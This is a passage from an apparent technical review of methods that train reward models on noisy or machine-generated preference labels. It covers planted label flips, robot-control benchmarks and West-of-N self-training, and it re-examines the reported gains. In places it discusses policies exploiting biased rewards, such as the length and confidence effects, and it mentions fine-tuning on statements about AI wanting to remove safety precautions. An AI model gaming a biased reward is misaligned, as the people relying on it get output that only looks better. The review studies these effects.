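| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and quiz accuracy stayed at the levels they had before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less clear that the policy was exploiting a reward for confidence. Shorter answers leave less room for hedging and for working towards an answer, so the penalty could have caused both changes directly. The experiment also used only one policy model and one reward model.

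Their second test re-examined a published method that corrects rewards for length. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Only the correlation within individual prompts affects the policy, however, and there four of the five models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction. In three of those four, the length bias was larger than before, regardless of its original direction. With best-of-N sampling on the corrected rewards, a length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

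Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction by running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different reference policies, then measuring true quality along with length, confidence and flattery in the responses. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. A team that uses pseudo-labels needs new human judgements of the policy's own responses for this test, because the teacher's judgements would contain the bias under test. The test can still miss a bias in any feature that the team did not measure.

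## Experiments with planted label errors

In a real project, nobody knows exactly how biased the teacher is. An experimenter can avoid this problem by taking labelled pairs, treating their labels as correct, and corrupting a chosen share of those labels. The experimenter then knows the teacher's error on every pair, can vary it while holding everything else fixed, and can score the trained model against the original labels.

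Planting errors also lets researchers check whether a method finds them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method that can reverse suspicious labels. With one setting, it reversed between 27% and 85% of the planted errors, depending on how clear-cut they were. With another setting, less suited to correcting labels, it estimated the reward just as accurately, so correcting more labels did not improve the estimate.

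However, the original labels are rarely clean. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset are noise. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing a random 20% of them all leaves 35% wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, and fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

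### A simulation with a known reward

ABC-Align adjusts how much human and teacher gradients count during training. Frankel and colleagues first tested it on artificial data, where each response was a list of 20 random numbers and its true reward was a weighted sum of them. Simulated people compared 50 pairs with slight noise. The teacher labelled 5,000 pairs using the true weights plus μ times a random unit vector, with μ ranging from 0 to 1. The reward model was also a weighted sum. Frankel and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 new pairs and averaged the results over 25 trials.

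When μ was 0.4 or less, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the teacher's labels alone. It beat labelled-only training and two unbiased corrections, PP-SSL and doubly robust self-training. As μ rose further, ABC-Align gave more weight to the human labels, and its accuracy declined gradually.

Even the most biased teacher in this simulation, at μ = 1, ranked about 93% of pairs correctly. The 20 true weights form a vector with a length of about 4.5, so adding a vector of length 1 turns it by about 13 degrees. Two linear rewards separated by an angle θ disagree on a share θ/180° of random pairs, so a 13-degree turn produces errors on about 7% of them. At μ = 0.4, the teacher ranked about 97% of pairs correctly. By comparison, a simple averaging rule fitted to 50 accurate labels would rank about 79% correctly. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about AI judges that agree with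 people on 70% or 80% of pairs.

Frankel and colleagues also split the test pairs at the median reward gap, and ABC-Align's gains came mainly from the pairs with small gaps. An error in the fitted gap reverses a ranking only if it is larger than the true gap, so even a noisy model ranks most large-gap pairs correctly. Suppose better training raises a linear model's accuracy from 79% to 93%. Its error rate then falls from about 8% to almost zero on the large-gap half, and from about 34% to 14% on the small-gap half. Correcting the small-gap rankings adds less reward than one might expect from the rise in accuracy, because the two responses in each pair are nearly equal.

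### Random flips in real preference data

In the next experiment, which used real text, Frankel and colleagues froze Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained only a final layer that turns its 3,072 internal features into a score. They used the Skywork Reward Preference dataset, which has about 80,000 pairs. They held out 2,000 for testing and kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the rest (roughly 780, 3,900 or 7,800 pairs). A simulated teacher labelled the others by reversing each original label with probability 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20.

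ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations. In the hardest combination, with 1% human labels and a flip rate of 0.20, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.70 for PP-SSL and 0.64 for labelled-only training. With 1% human labels and a flip rate of 0.05, it was more accurate than labelled-only training that had ten times as many human labels.

Pooled training and PP-SSL trailed ABC-Align by 3 to 7 points throughout. Pooled training was competitive with PP-SSL at a flip rate of 0.05 but fell behind as the rate rose. A 7-point deficit in the hardest setting would still leave pooled training near 0.70, well above labelled-only training, although Frankel and colleagues call the decline a collapse.

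They describe the simulated teacher as unbiased because it is equally likely to flip a label in either direction. Its average gradient is biased all the same. Let p be the probability that people prefer the first response, and q the probability that the reward model gives it. The average slope of the loss with respect to the gap is q − p under human labels. Under flipped labels it is

$$q - \big[\rho + (1-2\rho)p\big] = (q-p) + \rho(2p-1)$$

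The extra term vanishes only when people are evenly split. At the start of training, when q is one half for every pair, flips at ρ = 0.2 shorten the average gradient to 60% of what it would be without them but do not change its direction. Later they also limit how large the reward gaps grow, which is the scale effect derived earlier. Accuracy does not depend on scale, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step, undo much of the shortening. The Skywork sweep therefore mainly tests how well a method averages out noise. It does not show how a method copes with a teacher that reverses the labels for a whole class of pairs.

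ABC-Align's lead over pooled training in the hardest setting is larger than the theory suggests. About 77,000 teacher labels with 20% flips carry as much information as roughly 28,000 clean labels if the true gaps are near zero, or about 7,000 if the gaps are near 3. The 780 human labels therefore supply only 3% to 10% of the total information. Weighting such a small share better should not raise accuracy by 7 points, so part of the gain probably has another cause, such as a regularising effect or a poorly tuned baseline.

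### What the adaptive weights add

To test whether the adaptive rule helped, Frankel and colleagues also trained models with fixed weights, using 5% human labels and a flip rate of 0.10.

| Method | Best fixed weights | Accuracy with best fixed weights | Accuracy with adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-SSL | λ ≈ 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ABC-Align | human 0.2, teacher 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

ABC-Align's adaptive rule beats PP-SSL's by 4 points, but the best fixed versions of the two methods differ by only 2. Much of the lead therefore comes from PP-SSL's rule setting λ poorly, not from PP-SSL being unbiased.

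Pooled training is equivalent to a fixed ABC-Align mixture. When 5% of the labels are human, treating all labels equally gives the human gradient a weight of 0.05 and the teacher gradient a weight of 0.95. Accuracy rose almost steadily as the teacher's weight increased to 0.8. Unless accuracy drops sharply above that weight, pooled training should also score close to 0.69, and the adaptive rule would have no advantage. Yet in the main sweep, pooled training trails the adaptive rule by at least 3 points.

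The accuracies in the fixed-weight experiment are also lower than they should be. ABC-Align's adaptive rule scored 0.68, compared with 0.77 in the main sweep's hardest setting, even though that setting had a fifth as many human labels and twice the flip rate. PP-SSL scored 0.64, compared with 0.70 in the same main-sweep setting. The two sets of runs probably differed in training length or some other setting. Comparisons within the fixed-weight experiment may still hold, but they cannot confirm the size of the gains in the main sweep.

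Frankel and colleagues also tested the reward models on outside benchmarks, again with 5% human labels and a flip rate of 0.10. On RewardBench, ABC-Align scored 2.2 points above PP-SSL and 8.0 above labelled-only training. It also scored 2.4 points above PP-SSL on a mathematics test of best-of-k selection, which is a closer measure of policy quality than pairwise accuracy because the reward model has to pick a good response from several candidates.

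### Teachers with errors of their own

Random label flips are easier to handle than a real teacher's systematic errors, so Frankel and colleagues repeated the Skywork experiment with three smaller reward models as teachers. Their labels differed from human labels mostly over style, such as length and formatting. A fourth teacher had a randomly initialised scoring layer and had not been trained on preferences. All runs used 5% human labels.

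| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Labelled-only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Pooled training behaved as the theory predicts. Compared with labelled-only training, it gained 5 points with the best teacher and lost 11 with the random one. It was slightly worse even when the teacher agreed with people on 66% of pairs, so a teacher well above chance can still do harm. With the best teacher, pooled training reached only 0.71, while the teacher scored 0.82. The single trainable layer or the training budget seems to have limited what the models could learn.

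The ABC-Align column is harder to explain. ABC-Align gained 5 points from a teacher at chance level, even though such a teacher's labels contain no information about preferences. PP-SSL gained nothing, as one would expect.

Regularisation is the most likely explanation. Labelled-only training fitted 3,072 weights to about 3,900 pairs with the same number of updates as the other methods, so it could easily have overfitted. Labels unrelated to preferences behave much like labels flipped half the time, so 74,000 of them would penalise large gaps, as described earlier. The ABC-Align formula includes something similar, since it gives even a bad teacher a little weight. But a developer could get the same benefit without a teacher by using an ordinary penalty on the weights.

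With the best teacher, ABC-Align gains 10 points over labelled-only training, and regularisation might account for half of that. Two controls would settle whether it does: labelled-only training with a tuned penalty or early stopping, and a teacher that labels each pair at random. If either also gained 5 points, the other rows would need a new baseline.

The random layer might also have picked up a useful surface feature, but then it would have agreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Wu did find that a reward model trained on labels swapped half the time still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between reward and length. The linear correlation was only 0.15, about the same as for a model trained on unaltered labels.

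The second anomaly is that ABC-Align produced a better model with the 0.74-agreement teacher than with the 0.82 one. Pooled training and PP-SSL both did better with the 0.82 teacher. Unusually harmful errors in that teacher's labels could explain the ABC-Align result, but they should have hurt the other two methods as well.

Chance is a more plausible cause. With 2,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, and so does the difference in accuracy between two models that disagree on a fifth of the pairs. A 2-point difference is therefore weak evidence even before allowing for variation between training runs, and the table has no error bars. The 5-point gain from the random teacher is too large to come from the sampling of test pairs alone, so chance could explain it only if repeated training runs varied by several points.

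### Preference accuracy and policy quality

Frankel and colleagues ran two further experiments that train a policy, but only one of them measures what the policy writes.

In the first, they trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using a flip rate of 0.10.

| Trusted labels | Labelled-only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
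| 30% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align was more accurate on held-out pairs than labelled-only training with 30%. A pair counts as correct if the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. A policy can therefore score well even if training makes both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Accuracy here measures how well the policy ranks responses written by other models, so it could rise while the policy's own responses get worse.

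According to Pan and colleagues, even the trusted labels came from a language model, so the experiment tests how well each method recovers that model's judgements from a corrupted copy.

The second experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, on school mathematics problems. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward came from checking the answer on 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, and from a noisy teacher reward model on the rest. Frankel and colleagues measured the policy directly, using pass@1, the share of new GSM8K problems that it solves on its first attempt.

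Checking six times as many problems raised ABC-Align's pass@1 by 3.1 points, from 0.721 with 5% checked to 0.752 with 30%. Its lead over PP-SSL was smaller, at 1.5 to 2 points, and pooled and labelled-only training scored below PP-SSL. The lead over PP-SSL is modest, since a single score near 0.73 has a standard error of about 1.2 points on the usual GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems. It is more credible because it appears at all three label fractions.

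GRPO also protects the policy from some teacher errors. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers and divides by their spread, so a teacher that scores every answer to a problem too generously, or compresses its scale, does no harm. The rewards were scores for individual answers, not preference labels. The experiment supports mixing a trusted signal with a noisy one, but it does not directly test whether enlarging a preference dataset improves a policy.

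### Varying noise and dataset size together

In theory, more data should compensate for random flips but not for systematic errors. Im and Li tested the claim about random flips by varying both the flip rate and the number of examples. They drew points with 512 coordinates from two clusters, one for each preferred answer, and trained a linear model on 200, 600 or 2,000 of them. The flip rate rose from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, with 100 runs for each setting. They used the DPO loss and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic function with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

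With more examples, accuracy stayed close to its clean level up to higher flip rates. At a flip rate of one half it fell to chance regardless of the amount of data. Im and Li also prove that the error stays small as long as the flip rate ε satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where N is the number of examples and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Going from 200 examples to 2,000 shrinks the square root by a factor of about 2.6, so the model tolerates flip rates closer to one half. When the clusters are hard to separate, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same factor as in the information formula for flipped labels.

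Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, the first about willingness to make acausal trades and the second about desire to remove safety precautions, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The model's internal features separated the two kinds of answer much more clearly in the first set, where their averages were 18.3 apart, than in the second, where they were 5.1 apart. Accuracy on the first set also withstood higher flip rates. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the answers less clearly and was less robust on both sets, while an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model was the most robust. The same noisy teacher may therefore harm a weaker base model more.

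These tasks are simpler than comparing two long responses, because each example has only two possible answers. All the labels in a run shared one flip rate, with no trusted subset, so the experiment cannot show how much weight to give human labels. Frankel and colleagues varied the trusted set and the flip rate together in the Skywork sweep, but the teacher's errors were random there too.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also varied dataset size and label quality, but measured regret instead of accuracy. In 10% to 80% of the simulated pairs, it replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. About half the labels on those pairs would be wrong, which corresponds to overall flip rates of roughly 0.05 to 0.40. As the share of these pairs grew, regret on uncorrupted test data rose and varied more from run to run.

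The way the experimenter plants the flips matters when studying teachers with systematic errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a randomly initialised logistic model to calculate a flip probability from each pair's features, and reverses the label if that probability exceeds a threshold. Pairs with similar features then tend to receive the same wrong label, as they would from a biased judge. The paper scores the trained policies by win rate as well as accuracy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses random flips but also judges reward models by policy win rates, at flip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

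### Errors that accuracy hardly registers

Wu found that swapping labels shrank the average reward gap much faster than it lowered pairwise accuracy, so the choice of measure matters. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained two reward models of very different sizes, one with five random seeds and the other with three. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. The average reward gap halved at a swap rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. For small gaps, theory predicts halving at 25%.

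Benchmark accuracy can fall further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a RewardBench score of 0.843 with clean labels and 0.757 when half of the training labels were arbitrary, in which case roughly a quarter of all the labels would be wrong. With entirely arbitrary labels, the score was 0.532, close to chance. This result makes it even less likely that ABC-Align learned anything about preferences from its random teacher.

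Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the learned signal, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest margins left much of it intact. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss suggests the opposite, since a wrong label on an obvious pair should affect the model most. The slope argument concerns a single error, whereas Wu reversed whole groups of pairs, but that difference does not obviously explain the result. The ranking of pairs also depends on how one measures the margin, so the finding needs to be replicated with other measures.

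Wu generated 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, picked the best according to each corrupted reward model, and estimated the true quality of the picks with a judge model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores rose with the number of candidates at every swap rate, including 50%. The judge model was trained on the same dataset, so it probably shared some errors with the lightly corrupted models, and human raters might have found a larger loss.

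## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Researchers can score a policy in simulated robot tasks without a judge model like the one Wu used. The policy moves the joints of a virtual robot, and the simulator calculates a reward at every step from a formula its designers wrote. Researchers hide the formula from the policy, use it in place of a person to answer preference comparisons, and use it again to score the trained policy.

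Each preference pair in these experiments is two short clips of the robot's behaviour, called segments. The reward model scores every step, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the two totals.

The reward formula can still fail to measure what its designers wanted. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that on Door-Open, a robot-arm task from the Meta-World collection, the policy with the highest return (total reward) had a fairly low success rate. Studies that use Meta-World therefore often report the success rate.

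### SURF

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied self-training to this setting. They started from PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between collecting behaviour, asking for comparisons, and retraining the reward model and the policy. SURF adds a second term to PEBBLE's reward loss:

$$L_n(\phi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat p > \tau)\big]$$

The average covers unlabelled pairs of segments from the robot's past behaviour. For each pair, $\hat y$ is the segment that the current reward model scores higher, $\hat p$ is the model's probability that this segment is the preferred one, and $\ell(\hat y)$ is the loss with $\hat y$ as the label. Pairs with $\hat p$ below the threshold τ count as zero. Park and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 in their main experiments. The losses on human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs are separate averages, so adding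 unlabelled pairs does not reduce the weight of the human labels as it would in pooled training.

They set τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Even a small difference in reward per step can meet the lower threshold. A probability of 0.99 requires a total reward gap of 4.6 between two segments, which over 60 steps is only about 0.08 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

SURF's other addition is to crop each 60-step segment to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps. Both segments in a pair are cropped to the same length, and the pair keeps its original label. The reward model labels unlabelled pairs at full length but trains on the cropped versions, so it learns to make similar predictions for similar clips. Theories of self-training require this kind of regularisation. Cropping could mislabel a pair if it removes the decisive moment.

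Park and colleagues tested SURF on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. SURF beat PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks, which used between 400 and 10,000 labels. On four of them, it matched SAC, PEBBLE's policy-learning algorithm, when SAC was trained directly on the true reward. On Window Open, SURF matched SAC with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needs 2,500 to do the same. SURF also beat PEBBLE on the locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000 labels.

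These comparisons measure the combined effect of pseudo-labels and cropping. To separate them, Park and colleagues added each one separately to PEBBLE on a walking task with 100 labels, Window Open with 400 and Hammer with 10,000. Each helped without the other, and the two together did best. Pseudo-labels therefore account for some, but not all, of the sixfold reduction in labels needed on Window Open. Because the results are learning curves, it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. Before cropping, SURF's segments were also longer than PEBBLE's 50-step segments, so each label may have covered more behaviour.

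Pseudo-labels help even without cropping. This is slightly surprising because, at τ = 0.99, the loss on an accepted pair has a slope of at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a human label on a pair that the model scores equally. One possible explanation is that a flexible network soon fits 100 error-free labels almost perfectly. Their slopes then become tiny too, so the pseudo-labels contribute a larger share of the remaining gradient.

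On the walking task, SURF's advantage was largest with 50 or 100 labels and smaller with 200 or 400. The bias-variance trade-off predicts this, although PEBBLE also had less room to improve once it had more labels. Among thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999, only 0.95 did noticeably worse. Park and colleagues did not test SURF without a threshold, so we don't know how much harm unfiltered pseudo-labels would do.

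### LEASE

SURF's robot keeps acting in the simulator, which supplies fresh behaviour to label. LEASE is for offline learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Liu and colleagues therefore generate new segments by letting the current policy act inside models that predict the robot's next state. Three reward models label the segments in pairs. A filter keeps a pair if the reward models' average probability for the preferred segment is above one threshold and the standard deviation across the three is below another.

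Liu and colleagues used 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings. Six are of simulated robots walking and running, and six are of a simulated hand opening doors, hammering nails and turning a pen. Each reward model started from 100 labelled pairs. Crowd workers labelled the locomotion pairs, and the labels for the hand pairs came from the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained the policies with two offline algorithms, CQL and IQL, which both discourage actions that are rare in the recordings. The scores in the table are averages over three seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

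| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and filtered pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Over two thirds of the 5-point gain in the first row comes from one dataset, walker2d-medium-expert, where LEASE's score had a standard deviation of 18 across the three seeds. The row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that pseudo-labels can replace 1,900 human labels.

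LEASE's advantage also depends on the baseline. The scores for 2,000 labels come from an earlier project with different code. When Liu and colleagues ran that code with only 100 labels, it averaged 62.8 on locomotion with CQL, compared with 59.4 for their own labelled-only version. Against the older code, LEASE's advantage falls to 1.6 points, and without walker2d-medium-expert it trails by 0.4. On the hand tasks, LEASE leads the older code by 2.3 points, but that lead disappears without the pen-expert dataset.

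The second row shows tasks where more labels might have helped. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with IQL, the score was 91 with 2,000 labels, 59 with 100, and 60 after adding pseudo-labels. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to the narrow range of behaviour in the expert recordings, which also limits the segments that LEASE can generate. They did not report IQL results for the older code with 100 labels, so the change of code may also explain some of the gap.

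### What filtering adds

Unlike SURF, LEASE also compares filtered and unfiltered pseudo-labels, using the same 100 human labels in both cases. The table shows results for four of the six locomotion datasets.

| Dataset | CQL, labelled-only | CQL, unfiltered | CQL, filtered | IQL, labelled-only | IQL, unfiltered | IQL, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium | 77.4 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
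| hopper-medium | 55.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 48.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

Filtering helped in all eight comparisons. On average, unfiltered pseudo-labels lowered the score by about 1 point relative to labelled-only training, and filtered ones raised it by about 1.4. Both differences are small given only three seeds, but the consistent advantage of filtering is more convincing than either average.

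It is less clear why filtering helped. On three of the hand datasets, it raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels only from 85.4% to 87.4%. (Liu and colleagues claim gains of 2.8% to 6.9% on the individual datasets in their text, but their table shows 0.5 to 3.4 points.) The confidence threshold for the hand tasks was 0.95, so if the reward models had been well calibrated, fewer than 5% of the accepted labels would have been wrong. About 13% were wrong, which means the models were overconfident. A confidence filter cannot remove errors that a model is confident about.

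Liu and colleagues warn that a stricter filter leaves fewer pairs and a narrower range of behaviour, which can make the reward model worse. Their threshold tests with CQL support this on one task but not the other. On walker2d-medium, raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 cut the score from 78.4 to 70.6, well below the score from labelled-only training. On pen-expert, the same change raised the score from 127.0 to 130.6.

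The walker2d-medium results are also odd. Raising the limit on ensemble disagreement from 0.05 to 0.08 lowered the score to 72.4, yet removing the filter altogether gave 76.0. Three of the four threshold combinations tested did worse than no filter. Either the method is very sensitive to its thresholds or the scores vary more between runs than the reported standard deviations of 1 or 2 points suggest. The main results use the best combination for each of these two tasks, but a team working on a real robot would have no true reward with which to find it.

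Instead of discarding uncertain pairs, one can keep the data and assign it cautious rewards. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with numerical rewards rather than preferences, using a lower bound on the estimated reward as the pseudo-label. Across 20 simulated repetitions, this method clearly beat ordinary pseudo-labelling when the labelled data contained little exploration, and performed similarly when the data contained more. This fits the earlier argument that pessimism matters most where coverage is poor.

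### Teachers from outside the task

Some later methods replace self-training with labels from a model already trained on images and language. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, which uses such a model to score how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". ROVED adds up the scores over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as better.

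ROVED then compares each label with the current reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they strongly disagree. It sends some of the pairs in between to an oracle, which can be a person or a more expensive model, and uses the answers to fine-tune the teacher. A reversed label matches the reward model's own prediction, so ROVED is using self-training on those pairs. If the reward model is confidently wrong and the teacher is right, ROVED replaces the correct label with the wrong one.

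On Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels and beat SURF with the same number of oracle labels. ROVED differs from SURF in its teacher, its filter and how it chooses pairs for the oracle to label, so the comparison does not show which of these differences helped.

*TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40% of preference labels from vision-language models can be wrong, and concludes that these labels are not good enough to train a reward model without some way of removing errors. TREND trains three reward models and treats the pairs with the smallest losses as probably correct. Like Cleanlab, this approach is likely to miss the vision-language model's consistent errors, such as mistaking a hand near a drawer for a hand opening it.

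*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test on a physical robot arm. Its pseudo-labels come from optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections of data are. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. Adding 2,000 and 3,000 unlabelled pairs, respectively, produced better policies than the human labels alone. Each task had 50 recorded demonstrations, half of them successful. A person could have marked all 50 as successes or failures quite quickly, and those labels would be a useful baseline for judging the pseudo-labels.

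### Other explanations for the gains

The preference labels usually come from a scripted annotator, except in LEASE's locomotion data and the experiment on the physical robot arm. SURF's annotator always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, even when the difference is tiny, whereas people often disagree on close pairs. Scripted labels are therefore more informative than the same number of human ones. Labelled-only training performs better with them than it would with human labels, but they also improve the model that produces the machine labels for self-training, so it is hard to say which method they favour.

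In these tests, a reward model trained on crowd labels could learn the workers' preferences perfectly and still lose points under the simulator's formula. This would happen, for example, if the workers preferred a smoother gait to a faster one.

LEASE's gain may also come from extra data. The policy learns from the original recordings, so it does not benefit directly from more transitions, but the reward model trains on generated segments that labelled-only training does not use. Labelling those segments with the true reward would show how much of the possible gain LEASE achieves and how much it loses to wrong labels.

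In offline tasks, the policy may also hardly depend on the reward. If even correct labels make little difference to a task, pseudo-labels cannot show much benefit on it. Liu and colleagues ran the older code with 100, 500 and 1,000 labels on three datasets, and the scores differed by at most 1 point. With CQL, LEASE averaged 63.6 on locomotion from 20 labels and 64.4 from 100.

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training offline policies on rewards that contained no useful information. On a Meta-World task called Push, a policy trained with a reward of zero at every step scored 57.5. Two earlier methods that learned a reward from 10 comparisons scored 10.6 and 16.7, and OPRIDE scored 59.1. An offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded behaviour can do well without any reward if the recordings are good, and a badly learned reward can draw it away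 from that behaviour. The reward clearly mattered on other tasks, such as Sweep, where the zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE 78.5. Offline studies of pseudo-labels should therefore include a zero-reward baseline.

OPRIDE uses no pseudo-labels. For its 10 comparisons, it chooses the pairs on which its estimates of long-term reward disagree most. On seven Meta-World tasks, this raised the average score from 58 with randomly chosen pairs to 83, with the same number of labels and the same policy training. Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models, as SURF does, gave an average of 57.

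## Experiments in which language reward models label their own data

No formula scores a summary the way a simulator scores a robot, so researchers who test self-training on text measure it with held-out human choices and judge models. The most informative comparison comes from Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*. The policy writes k responses to a new prompt, the teacher picks the best and the worst, and these two become a new pair with the best marked as preferred. (The name combines "best of N" and "worst of N", where N is the number written here as k.)

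The teacher reads two responses together and outputs which is better. Such a model can be more accurate than one that scores each response separately, because its choices need not fit a single ranking. The student is an ordinary reward model, since policy training needs a score for each response. Comparing every pair of 64 responses would take 2,016 judgements, so Pace and colleagues run a knockout tournament that takes 94. After 32 first-round comparisons, they compare winners with winners until one overall winner remains, and losers with losers until one overall loser remains.

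### A guarantee for the labels

Write $P^*(y \succ y')$ for the probability that people prefer y to y′, and $P_\theta(y \succ y')$ for the teacher's estimate. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, for any prompt or pair. Pace and colleagues prove that, as k grows without limit, people would agree with the label on the best-worst pair with probability at least 1−2ε. The proof is a chain of three steps:

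$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \;\ge\; P_\theta(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the teacher's error. The middle step holds because the teacher is most confident about the pair made up of the best and worst responses. The chain holds for every pair y and y′ that the policy could write, so if people are certain about at least one such pair, the right-hand side reaches 1−2ε.

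Under the Bradley-Terry model people are never certain, so if the largest reward gap among the policy's responses is 3, the guarantee falls to 0.95−2ε. The assumption about ε is much stronger, because it covers the teacher's worst error on any pair. A teacher could be within 5 percentage points of the truth almost everywhere but wrong by 60 points on responses that end with an invented quotation, which would make ε 0.6 and the guarantee worthless. Selection makes this worse because searching 64 responses for the most confident preference tends to find the responses that the teacher misjudges most.

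### Results on Reddit summaries

Pace and colleagues tested the method on the summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The policy, teacher and student were all versions of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The teacher learned from half of the human pairs. The policy then wrote 64 summaries for each prompt in the other half, and the student trained on equal numbers of human and best-worst pairs.

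The table compares this with two simpler kinds of self-training. In naive self-training, the teacher labels two random summaries. The other kind pairs the best of the 64 summaries with a random one.

| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Accuracy where labellers were confident | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| With naive self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
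| With best-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| With best-worst pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Each student's win rate is how often a smaller judge model preferred the student's pick from 64 summaries to a single summary from the policy. The judge was trained on held-out human-labelled pairs and agreed with people on 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the rise from 85.2% to 90.4% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise to 87.0% could be.

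Pace and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the human pairs, and found that best-worst pairs gave a gain similar to or larger than that from the second half of the human data. They compare their method's gain of up to 2.3% with the gain of about 1% that Stiennon and colleagues found from doubling the human data. The Reddit gain in the table is 1.6 points, which is 2.3% of 70.9, so the 2.3% may be a relative increase and the 1% an absolute one.

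Even a fair tie would not show that the teacher's labels are as good as people's. The extra human-labelled pairs often contain summaries from other models, while the best-worst pairs contain summaries from the policy itself. Comparing the labels alone would require people to label the policy's summaries too.

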